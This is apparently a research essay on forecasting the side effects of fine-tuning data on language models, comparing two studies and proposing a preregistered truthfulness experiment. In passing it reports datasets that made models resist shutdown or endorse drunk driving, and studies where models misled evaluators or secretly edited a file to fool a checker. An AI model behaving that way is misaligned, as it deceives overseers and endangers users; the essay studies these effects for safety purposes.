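The first forecaster correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of a "yes" and a "no". The second forecaster's probabilities are all half as large, so the ranking and the AUROC are the same, but the Brier score is worse because the probabilities are further from how often the event happened. A developer needs only a good ranking to choose the safer of two datasets, but to decide whether a single dataset is safe enough to use, she needs probabilities that match how often the event happens.

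On the real test, a forecaster who always predicted 22 per cent would have a Brier score of about 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.5.

### Weak readers and a better formula

Chen and colleagues first gave the questions to 17 frontier language models. Each model received a definition of the failure mode, ten of the test questions, 100 training examples, and the target model's failure rate before training. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. On a version of the test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Showing more training examples did not improve the forecasts of the two models the researchers checked.

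The researchers also had each target model forecast its own behaviour after training, in case it could do so better than other models could. The AUROC was 0.448, but the target models were less capable than the other forecasters, so they may have been worse at forecasting in general.

Results from other models were more useful. When three frontier models were also shown how weaker models had changed after training on the same data, their AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first such result, so a pilot run on one small model could give developers much of the benefit. Fine-tuning the open model Inkling on the outcomes of earlier questions gave an AUROC of 0.682.

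The best forecaster combines four numbers:

| Signal | How the researchers obtain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (a) | The share of earlier training runs in which this failure mode became more common | +0.96 |
| Specific flaw (c) | A language model's score for how coherently the data promote this failure mode | −0.50 |
| Broadest flaw (m) | The highest such score for any of the failure modes | +2.40 |
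| Prior tendency (t) | How often the target model chooses the bad options before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

The second and third signals come from reading the data. GPT-5 searches the dataset, samples 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any harmful patterns and how common they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some of the examples, then scores the data from 0 to 100 for each failure mode. The score is high if the flaw looks like a consistent trait that a model would adopt and low if it looks like scattered noise. The researchers average five such readings.

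They then fit a logistic regression to the outcomes of earlier training runs, which gives

probability of "yes" = σ(−1.97 + 0.96a − 0.50c + 2.40m − 0.19t),

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model and each signal counts standard deviations above or below its average. If all four signals are average, the forecast is σ(−1.97), or 12 per cent. If both scores from reading the data are one standard deviation above average, it rises to σ(−0.07), or 48 per cent.

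The two scores from reading the data have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can raise one weight and lower the other with little effect on the forecast. The negative weight on the specific flaw therefore does not mean that sycophantic data make sycophancy less likely. Removing the score for that flaw barely changed the AUROC.

This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134, and was right 69.7 per cent of the time on the test with equal numbers of each answer. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the questions almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, when the researchers put the same four numbers in its prompt. But its Brier score was 0.206, worse than predicting 22 per cent every time. Much of its earlier difficulty therefore came from lacking the right information, but it still could not give accurate probabilities once it had that information.

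### The missing measurement of the model

The base rate alone had an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any frontier model prompted without the extra signals or results. But the base rate doesn't depend on the dataset, so it is the same for all questions about a single failure mode, and its AUROC among them is exactly 0.5. For these questions, adding the broadest-flaw score to the base rate and the model's prior tendency raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80. Developers choosing between datasets therefore gain something from having a language model read the data.

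Of the four signals, the target model's prior tendency is closest to salience. By itself it had an AUROC of 0.410, so models that chose more bad options before training were, if anything, less likely to count as a "yes". This is weak evidence against salience. Chen and colleagues explain that the negative relationship within a failure mode largely results from the scoring, because the outcome is an increase over the starting rate and a higher starting rate leaves less room for one.

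The signal also records what a model says, which may not reflect how easily it could learn to say something else. The target models chose bad options only about 3 per cent of the time before training. A model could represent flattery very clearly and still almost never flatter anyone. The training examples here supply the bad answers, so the model doesn't have to produce them itself, as it would in reinforcement learning.

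A forecaster who only reads the data can't predict how one model will differ from another, so a better measurement of the model could improve forecasts a great deal. Chen and colleagues found that the failure mode accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes, the dataset for 33 per cent and the model for 19 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent depended on the particular combination of model and dataset, although this share also includes random error. They acknowledge that their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, and say the clearest way to improve it is to get a stronger signal from the model. They could not use the method of Wang and colleagues, which adds the data's average activation to the model, because they had no access to the activations of the commercial models they tested.

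### From test answers to conversations

The forecasts predict answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently in conversation. Chen and colleagues looked into this by using their forecaster to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training dataset. A language model removed the 244 conversations that showed any failure the forecaster had predicted. For four models, fine-tuning on the remaining conversations added less misbehaviour on the multiple-choice tests than fine-tuning on all 1,000, though three of the four reductions were very small. For GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better than removing the ones the method chose.

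GPT-5.5 then held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning their behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning on all the data raised the average rating by 0.13, and fine-tuning on the cleaned data raised it by 0.09. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

This study used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, on datasets of 1,000 examples. Human feedback usually takes the form of comparisons, and one such dataset, HH-RLHF, has about 160,000 of them. We don't know whether the same four signals would work on comparison data at that scale.

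### Data that look ordinary

A careful reader can often see what is wrong with Chen and colleagues' data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) instead set out to produce datasets that make a model show some new behaviour, but that look like ordinary training data and give a reader no reason to expect that behaviour. Researchers already knew of only dozens of such cases, including the business training that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

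In one of their methods, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another model turns each description into about 150 questions and answers. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset and measure how often it shows the target behaviour. They also have a language model judge how harmless the data look. The best descriptions go into the next round along with slightly edited copies, and the process repeats for 40 rounds. Three other methods supplied more candidates. The researchers then rescored the models' answers with a stronger judge that had not been used in the search, and kept 6,575 of 9,119 datasets.

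The datasets cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, and talking like someone from the nineteenth century. One dataset contains friendly advice about leftover chicken, taco spices and how to explain addition to a child. A model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home. The effects were often modest, and in this case 27 of 80 test answers showed some sign of the behaviour.

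### Researchers against a language model

Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick which of the eight behaviours each one causes. They left out four participants who failed an easy check question. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

After the study, the researchers discovered that every one of these datasets caused at least one behaviour besides its target. They decided to accept any behaviour that a dataset reliably caused, which raised the expected score from guessing to about 50 per cent. The results under both rules were:

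| | Only the target counts | Any behaviour the data cause counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |

The looser rule makes it hard to tell which forecasters can predict the outcome from the data. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so a forecaster who always predicted that result would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, more often than the researchers were. GPT-5.6 Sol made this prediction in 64 of the 82 trials in which it missed the target, and 44 of those 64 predictions counted as correct.

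The stricter rule is therefore a better test of reading, and the model still did much better than the researchers. The comparison was not quite equal, however, because the model saw each dataset in full, while the researchers saw ten examples unless they asked for more, which they did in 35 per cent of trials. The researchers also typically spent less than three minutes on each dataset.

The choice of datasets also affected the model's score. To get a range of difficulty, Ye and colleagues chose equal numbers of datasets where none, one, two or all three of a group of GPT-5.6 models had identified the target. This fixed the group's average accuracy at 50 per cent in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, so its score of 57 per cent may not reflect its accuracy on the whole collection.

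### Do the effects belong to the data?

A forecaster who never sees the model can succeed only if different models learn much the same thing from the same data. To check this, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For 72 per cent of the datasets, the target behaviour became more common in all five models. They conclude that the effects are largely properties of the data.

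This figure may be too high. Ye and colleagues counted an effect whenever fine-tuning made a behaviour more common, but they later found that ordinary training data also does this for some behaviours. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each increase with the drift caused by harmless data. Ye and colleagues adopted a similar standard in an extended release of their collection. When they retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 datasets from that release, only 66 per cent caused their target behaviour again. Most of the failures were datasets with weak effects, where a small random change can decide the outcome. Even an excellent forecaster could not be certain about these cases, which is a good reason to ask for probabilities.

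Data that surprise readers also transfer less well to other models. The target behaviour appeared in all five other models 84 per cent of the time when all three GPT-5.6 models had identified it, and 53 per cent of the time when none had. The effects that readers miss may depend more on the model, in which case measuring the model would help most where reading the data fails. But they may also just be weaker, and so harder to notice and reproduce.

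### Why the same model looks weak and strong

GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than a coin flip in one study and clearly beat human experts in the other. The main reason is that the two studies set it different tasks:

| | Chen and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will this failure mode become more common in this model? | Which of these eight behaviours do the data cause? |
| Can the answer be "none"? | Yes, for 78% of questions the failure mode did not increase | No |
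| Result from guessing | AUROC 0.5 | 12.5% or 50% correct |
| Frontier models that only read the data | AUROC 0.48–0.65 | 57% or 86% correct for GPT-5.6 Sol |

In the second study, the forecaster knows that there will be an effect and only has to find the best match among eight options. In the first, she must also judge whether the effect will be large enough to count, and the threshold differs between models. Her AUROC also depends on how she ranks questions about different failure modes against each other, so it falls if she doesn't know which failure modes are common.

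Ye and colleagues left out a "none of the above" option because language models chose it too often in an early trial. This fits the results of the first study. Language models seem better at recognizing which behaviour a dataset favours than at judging whether the dataset will have any effect. A developer has to start by judging whether her data will have a side effect, since nobody tells her that they will.

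### Truth and agreement in the same examples

Neither study tested whether a model will learn truthfulness or a proxy that fits the same labels. The flaw is easy to see in Chen and colleagues' sycophancy data, where the assistant praises business ideas that a reader can tell are bad. In most human feedback, the preferred answer is both true and agreeable, so a reader finds nothing wrong with it. In the first section's table, only the label on the lightning sentence is mistaken, and a reader who believed the myth would miss it. A language model may recognize more myths than the raters do. But noticing the mistake would not be enough for a forecast, because the outcome also depends on how easily the target model can extract each rule.

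Ye and colleagues' extended collection is somewhat closer to this problem. It includes datasets that make a model describe the Earth as flat, deny climate change, or give wrong answers to school mathematics problems. But the researchers searched for data that cause one chosen behaviour, and did not test which of two rules a model learns when the data fit both.

Researchers could adapt either study by preparing feedback datasets with known numbers of mistaken labels and asking forecasters how often a model trained on each one will repeat the raters' mistakes on new questions. The researchers could make a second set of forecasts from description lengths measured in the model before training. Comparing the Brier scores of the two sets would show whether measuring the model predicts the outcome better than reading the data.

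## What stands in the way of a forecast about truthfulness?

Suppose a company wants to make a pretrained model truthful about health, history and everyday science. It plans to pay raters to mark 10,000 answers as true or false, and asks a forecaster what fine-tuning on those labels will teach the model. She has to name the rules the model might learn, find claims that those rules would label differently, and measure how easily the model can extract each rule. Then she has to count the labels that favour each rule and allow for what happens during training.

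### Naming the rules

Suppose a forecaster starts with four rules the model might learn: favour answers that are true, that match common belief, that match the raters' own beliefs, or that sound confident. Her measurements can rank only the rules on this list. If raters also tend to accept answers that contain precise numbers, and nobody thinks of this, the model may learn to favour precise numbers even though every measurement in the forecast was correct.

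Movva and colleagues' method could add to the list, but it can't find every feature, so the forecaster should give some probability, say 10 per cent, to "none of these rules". The company can check this after training. If the model makes many more mistakes than one trained on correct labels, even on claims where all the named rules agree, it has probably learned something that wasn't on the list.

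### Claims that nobody can check

To measure extractability, the forecaster needs correctly labeled claims that the raters are wrong about. She can look up whether lightning strikes twice, but there may be nobody who knows whether two new drugs are safe together, and the company most needs a forecast for questions like the second. Where she has correct labels, the company could train on them instead, although measuring may take far fewer claims than training.

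The forecaster could also measure extractability on easy questions and assume that the same rule is easier to extract on hard ones.

Experiments by Burns and colleagues bear on this assumption. They trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, setting the maximum difficulty rating between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Results were better on language tasks, where large models trained only on easy examples often did well, although accuracy generally rose as the researchers included harder ones.

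When GPT-4 judged which questions were easy, training on the easiest 30 or 50 per cent also worked well on the rest. However, GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, and the extra context may make some of them easier for a small model. If so, the result is weaker evidence that training on easy questions works for hard ones.

These experiments measured accuracy after training on correct labels, but the forecaster needs to know whether the order of extractability stays the same across topics. A model might represent the truth about spiders' legs clearly, but represent what doctors usually say about a drug more clearly than what the drug does. This is a real possibility because the truth probes in earlier research often lost accuracy on harder or unfamiliar questions.

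She can test the assumption on claims that specialists can check. She would sort them by difficulty, measure the ratio of description lengths on the easy ones, and use that to predict the ratio on the hard ones. If the predictions fail, she shouldn't rely on easy questions. If they succeed, she still has to extrapolate from the hardest claims anyone can check to claims nobody can check.

### When the labels favour the raters

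In the controlled experiments on extractability, including those by Cruz and colleagues, every training example that distinguished the intended rule from the proxy was evidence against the proxy. The company's labels instead follow what the raters believe, so every mistaken belief produces evidence against truthfulness, and collecting more of the same data adds evidence for the wrong rule.

The formula of a fixed cost plus a cost per label shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the raters are wrong on 3 per cent of the 10,000 labels, and the model could predict every one of these errors from their beliefs. The rule "say what the raters believe" then fits every label and costs nothing beyond its fixed cost. The rule "say what is true" also has to pay for 300 exceptions. If it gives the true answer a probability of 97 per cent each time, it pays on average

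0.97 × log₂(1/0.97) + 0.03 × log₂(1/0.03) = 0.0426 + 0.1518 ≈ 0.194 bits per label,

or 1,944 bits for the whole dataset. If truth is 500 bits cheaper to specify, it loses its lead after 500/0.194, or about 2,600 labels.

Common belief can be added to the comparison. Suppose it is 100 bits cheaper to specify than truth but gets 6 per cent of the labels wrong, which costs 0.327 bits per label. These are the total costs in bits, leaving out the fixed cost of truth:

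| Rule | 500 labels | 2,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What most people believe | 64 | 555 | 3,174 |
| What is true | 97 | 389 | 1,944 |
| What the raters believe | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The total description is shortest with common belief as the rule at 500 labels, with truth at 2,000 and with the raters' beliefs at 10,000. Marty and colleagues call the middle range a robustness window, and suggest that limiting the amount of data can protect a model from learning an unreliable rule. In this example, the window runs from about 750 to 2,600 labels. Preference datasets are often much larger. HH-RLHF has 160,800 labels, and at that size truth would have to take about 31,000 fewer bits to describe than the raters' beliefs for its total to stay shorter.

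The fixed description lengths are invented, and the calculation also makes three simplifying assumptions. One is that the model is an ideal coder that always finds the shortest description, which real networks don't always do. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) reports that image models sometimes favoured an easy feature over a harder one that predicted the labels better. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, this happened when the easy feature had a linear relationship to the labels and the better one did not. A model might therefore stay truthful well beyond 2,600 labels if truth is the easier rule, or never become truthful if common belief is even easier.

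The calculation also assumes that the raters' beliefs explain all of their errors. If they explain only half, the difference between the two rules falls to 0.082 bits per label, and truth leads until about 6,100 labels. Finally, the calculation leaves out random mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, on the assumption that they affect both rules equally. They narrow the difference, because the truth rule already includes an allowance for exceptions. If raters also press the wrong button 5 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.105 bits per label, and truth leads until about 4,800 labels.

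The same formula shows how much the forecaster's checked claims could help as training data. Suppose the company adds 200 claims that the raters would have got wrong, with correct labels. The raters' beliefs now fail on 200 of 10,200 labels and truth fails on 300. Encoding truth's failures now takes 532 more bits than encoding those of the raters' beliefs, down from 1,944, which is close to truth's 500-bit advantage. With 250 such claims, truth needs fewer bits in total again.

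This weakens the case for keeping the checked claims for measurement. But real models may need many more checked claims than an ideal coder would, as the language models in the grammar experiments often did. A model could also learn to tell the truth on the topics those claims cover and follow the raters elsewhere. The company would have to keep some claims out of training to find out.

### Are human errors cheap to learn?

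The weak-to-strong experiments offer some evidence against this pessimistic calculation. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, even though the labels rewarded copying. In a few of the settings where the auxiliary confidence loss worked best, Burns and colleagues found that the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels. A small model's errors seem to be hard for a large model to learn.

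Pretraining may reduce the number of bits needed to specify the raters' beliefs, as Marty and colleagues suggest it does for more reliable rules. The pretraining text contains popular myths, arguments between people who believe them and people who don't, and articles that explain why so many people get them wrong. A model that predicts this text well probably represents much of what people believe. If pretraining reduced truth's advantage from 500 bits to 50, about 260 labels would eliminate it.

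Many rating errors come from tiredness or misreading, and pretraining text doesn't help much in predicting those. It also contains nothing about a particular rater's private opinions. The errors most likely to affect the model are those that many raters share and many people have written about. Even for these, articles that correct a myth may make the truth, as well as the myth, easier to extract.

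The company could try to remove the errors by keeping only the labels that raters are sure about. Burns and colleagues did this with a small model's labels, keeping the 5 to 20 per cent in which it was most confident. This helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60 per cent accuracy, and stopped helping at 70 to 80 per cent. It would also fail to remove any myths that raters confidently believe.

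### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré propose keeping the mistaken labels but interpreting them differently. If developers knew what a rater believed about an answer, they could treat her label as a judgment of the answer as she understood it.

Their method uses two versions of a capable model's activations. One version is meant to represent an answer as the rater understands it, and the other is the model's ordinary representation. Researchers train a linear probe with weights w on the first version and apply it to the second:

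rater's score = w · (activations that reflect the rater's beliefs)

actual value = w · (ordinary activations).

Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A rater who thinks that lightning never strikes twice marks that claim as good. In the version of the activations that reflects her beliefs, the number is 1, so her label fits the rule that true claims are good, and her mistake no longer counts as evidence against that rule. In the ordinary version the number is 0, so a probe that uses the same rule rejects the claim.

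The difficulty is producing the first version, which Lang and Forré call the most speculative part of their proposal. If the rater's only disadvantage is that she didn't see something, researchers can hide it from the model too. Hiding information doesn't help with myths, because the rater has read the whole sentence. Lang and Forré also suggest prompting or fine-tuning the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier training checkpoint that may have the same blind spots as a person.

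A prompt may change what the model says without changing how it represents the claim. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to speak as historical figures, Llama's truth probe scores hardly changed. If the lightning claim still looks false in the activations meant to reflect the rater's beliefs, her label still contradicts truth.

Another problem follows from Lang and Forré's own condition for removing ambiguity. Suppose the activations include another number that shows whether this rater believes the claim. In the version of the activations that reflects her beliefs, this number always equals the one for truth, because believing a claim means taking it to be true. The probe could put all its weight on truth, all on her belief, or half on each, and fit her labels equally well. On the ordinary activations for the lightning claim, these three probes would give scores of 0, 1 and 0.5.

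The theory allows developers to rule out some weights in advance, so they could forbid any weight on the rater's belief. But to find the part of the activations that represents her belief, they would need separating examples, which the forecaster lacks.

With ordinary feedback, raters must also recognize each kind of fault at least sometimes. If they never notice an invented citation, their feedback can't show how much they would mind one. Lang and Forré also assume that raters give numerical scores. If raters compare responses instead, the theoretical guarantee no longer holds for typical language models, and the effect in practice is an open question.

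A model of rater beliefs could still help the forecaster find separating examples. If raters are wrong on 3 per cent of claims, specialists would have to check about 6,700 random claims to find 200 rater errors. If the forecaster instead picks claims on which the simulated rater disagrees with the model's ordinary answer, and a third of these are rater errors, the specialists would need to check only 600. This search would miss any error that the model shares with the raters.

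### What changes during training

The forecaster measures the model's representations before training, but fine-tuning changes them. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposes that a network strengthens the features that most affect its predictions. A simple feature that correlates with the labels affects the predictions early, so training strengthens it. In one of the paper's examples, a network trained to recognize lipstick relied on people's eyes. Similarly, if the raters' beliefs affect the model's predictions slightly more than the truth does at first, training could widen the gap.

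Hermann and Lampinen found that training suppressed some features that a network didn't use, even when those features predicted the label perfectly, although a classifier could often still partly decode them. But Burns and colleagues found in their weak-to-strong experiments that training on mistaken labels made the correct answers easier to decode. They relate this to a 2023 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models trained on biased labels gave very biased answers but had strong linear representations of the intended concept. A model may therefore represent truth more clearly after training and still not use that representation.

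The forecaster can repeat her measurements during a short pilot run. She could also use the actual feedback to train only a linear classifier on the frozen model. In the weak-to-strong experiments, this method was much faster than full fine-tuning and showed broadly similar patterns, though its accuracy was lower. The changes in representation may therefore matter less for comparing datasets than for predicting exact error rates.

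Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it searches for answers that score well. Suppose a model could give 1,000 answers to a question, and the reward model gives its highest score to 30 of them, 20 true and 10 false. The mistaken scores affect only 1 per cent of the possible answers. But if training teaches the model to choose equally among those 30, it will give a false answer a third of the time.

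Lang and Forré cite examples of this kind of failure. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, language models misled people with limited time or skill into overestimating the quality of the models' answers and computer programs. In another 2024 study, a model secretly changed a file to make a simulated evaluator believe the model had completed a checklist.

A forecast for the reward model therefore doesn't settle what the final model will do. The forecaster should make a second forecast once the reward model exists. She could generate many answers to each question, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and have specialists check a sample of the kept answers. This imitates some of the pressure of reinforcement learning without running it, but it won't reveal answers that the model learns to give only after long training.

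### Blended rules and stronger models

A model can learn a mix of truth and the raters' beliefs. Suppose the raters' errors all concern three subjects, and each exception takes 100 bits to specify. The rule "tell the truth except on these three subjects" then takes 300 bits more to specify than truth, but after about 1,500 labels it gives a shorter total description of the rule and labels together. That description is never longer than the one using the raters' full set of beliefs, which take 500 bits more to specify than truth.

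A model may learn truthfulness on some subjects and a proxy on others, so the forecaster can predict a rate for each subject instead of choosing one outcome for the whole model. She might forecast that the model will repeat the raters' errors on 70 per cent of claims about diet and 10 per cent of claims about history. This requires examples from each subject that distinguish truthfulness from the proxy, which makes the shortage of checked claims worse.

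She may also want to apply what she learned from a small model to a much stronger one. She can measure the stronger model's activations, but the rule for turning them into a forecast would come from smaller models that someone has already trained. That rule may not hold for the stronger model, since model size had different effects on language tasks and chess in the weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues list reliable extrapolation across model sizes as an open question.

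They also point out that people wrote down the answers to many of today's test questions, so the models may have seen them in pretraining. A future model may discover things no one has written about. Those truths could be harder to extract, while the raters' beliefs would be as well documented as they are now. A forecaster could imitate this by removing all text about the correct answers on some subject from a small model's pretraining data, but leaving the evidence needed to work them out. Pretraining a new model would take far more compute than fine-tuning an existing one.

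### A test with forecasts registered in advance

An experiment can avoid the shortage of checked claims by using raters who know less than the researchers. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders, aged about eight or nine, supervise a strong model. Adults can check the children's answers, and many of the children's mistakes are common misconceptions that people have written about.

The researchers would collect simple claims about science and everyday life, ask the children whether each is true, and look up the correct answers. They would prepare three sets of 10,000 labels for the same claims, each with 300 errors. The errors would come from the children in one set, from a small language model in another, and from random changes to correct labels in the third. From each set they would also take samples of 1,000 and 3,000 labels with the same error rate, which makes nine datasets.

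The researchers would fine-tune four pretrained models of different sizes on each dataset, along with two altered copies of one model. One copy would first get extra pretraining on text about children's misconceptions, and the other on reference works, to change how easily each can extract truth and the children's beliefs. The researchers would have to confirm this change by measuring description lengths. Training six models on nine datasets, with three repetitions, would take 162 runs.

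The researchers would keep some subjects out of the training data, so that a model couldn't pass the test by remembering particular myths. From these subjects, they would take 400 claims that the children get wrong, half of them false claims that the children accept and half true claims that they reject. They would do the same for the small model's errors. They would set aside a separate group of claims from other subjects to measure extractability.

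Before the final training runs, four forecasters would each publish the probability that the trained model will repeat the error, for every test claim and every run. The first would use description lengths and the number of errors in the data, with a formula fitted to earlier runs on the two smallest models. The second would be a language model that reads the training data, and the third would use a pilot run on 500 labels. The fourth would always predict the average rate from the earlier runs. A separate team would keep the test claims' correct answers and train the models. The largest model would be held out while the methods are developed, just as Burns and colleagues held out GPT-4 and about half of their language tasks while developing theirs.

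The forecasts would then be compared by Brier score. Suppose a model repeats the children's error on 280 of the 400 claims, or 70 per cent. A forecaster who gave every claim a probability of 65 per cent would score 0.2125, and one who gave 40 per cent would score 0.30. A forecaster who could tell which errors the model would repeat could score much lower than either.

The altered copies provide the clearest test of whether extractability matters. Their training labels are identical, so a forecaster who only reads the data has to make the same forecast for both. If the copies behave differently and the description lengths predict the difference, measuring the model provides information that reading the data can't. To be worth making, the measurements would also have to forecast better than the pilot run, since it uses the model too.

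Comparing the three kinds of error tests the bit calculation. If the calculation is roughly right, models should repeat the children's errors more often as the dataset grows, but not random errors. If larger models repeat the small model's errors less often but the children's errors more often, the encouraging trend in the weak-to-strong experiments doesn't extend to human raters.
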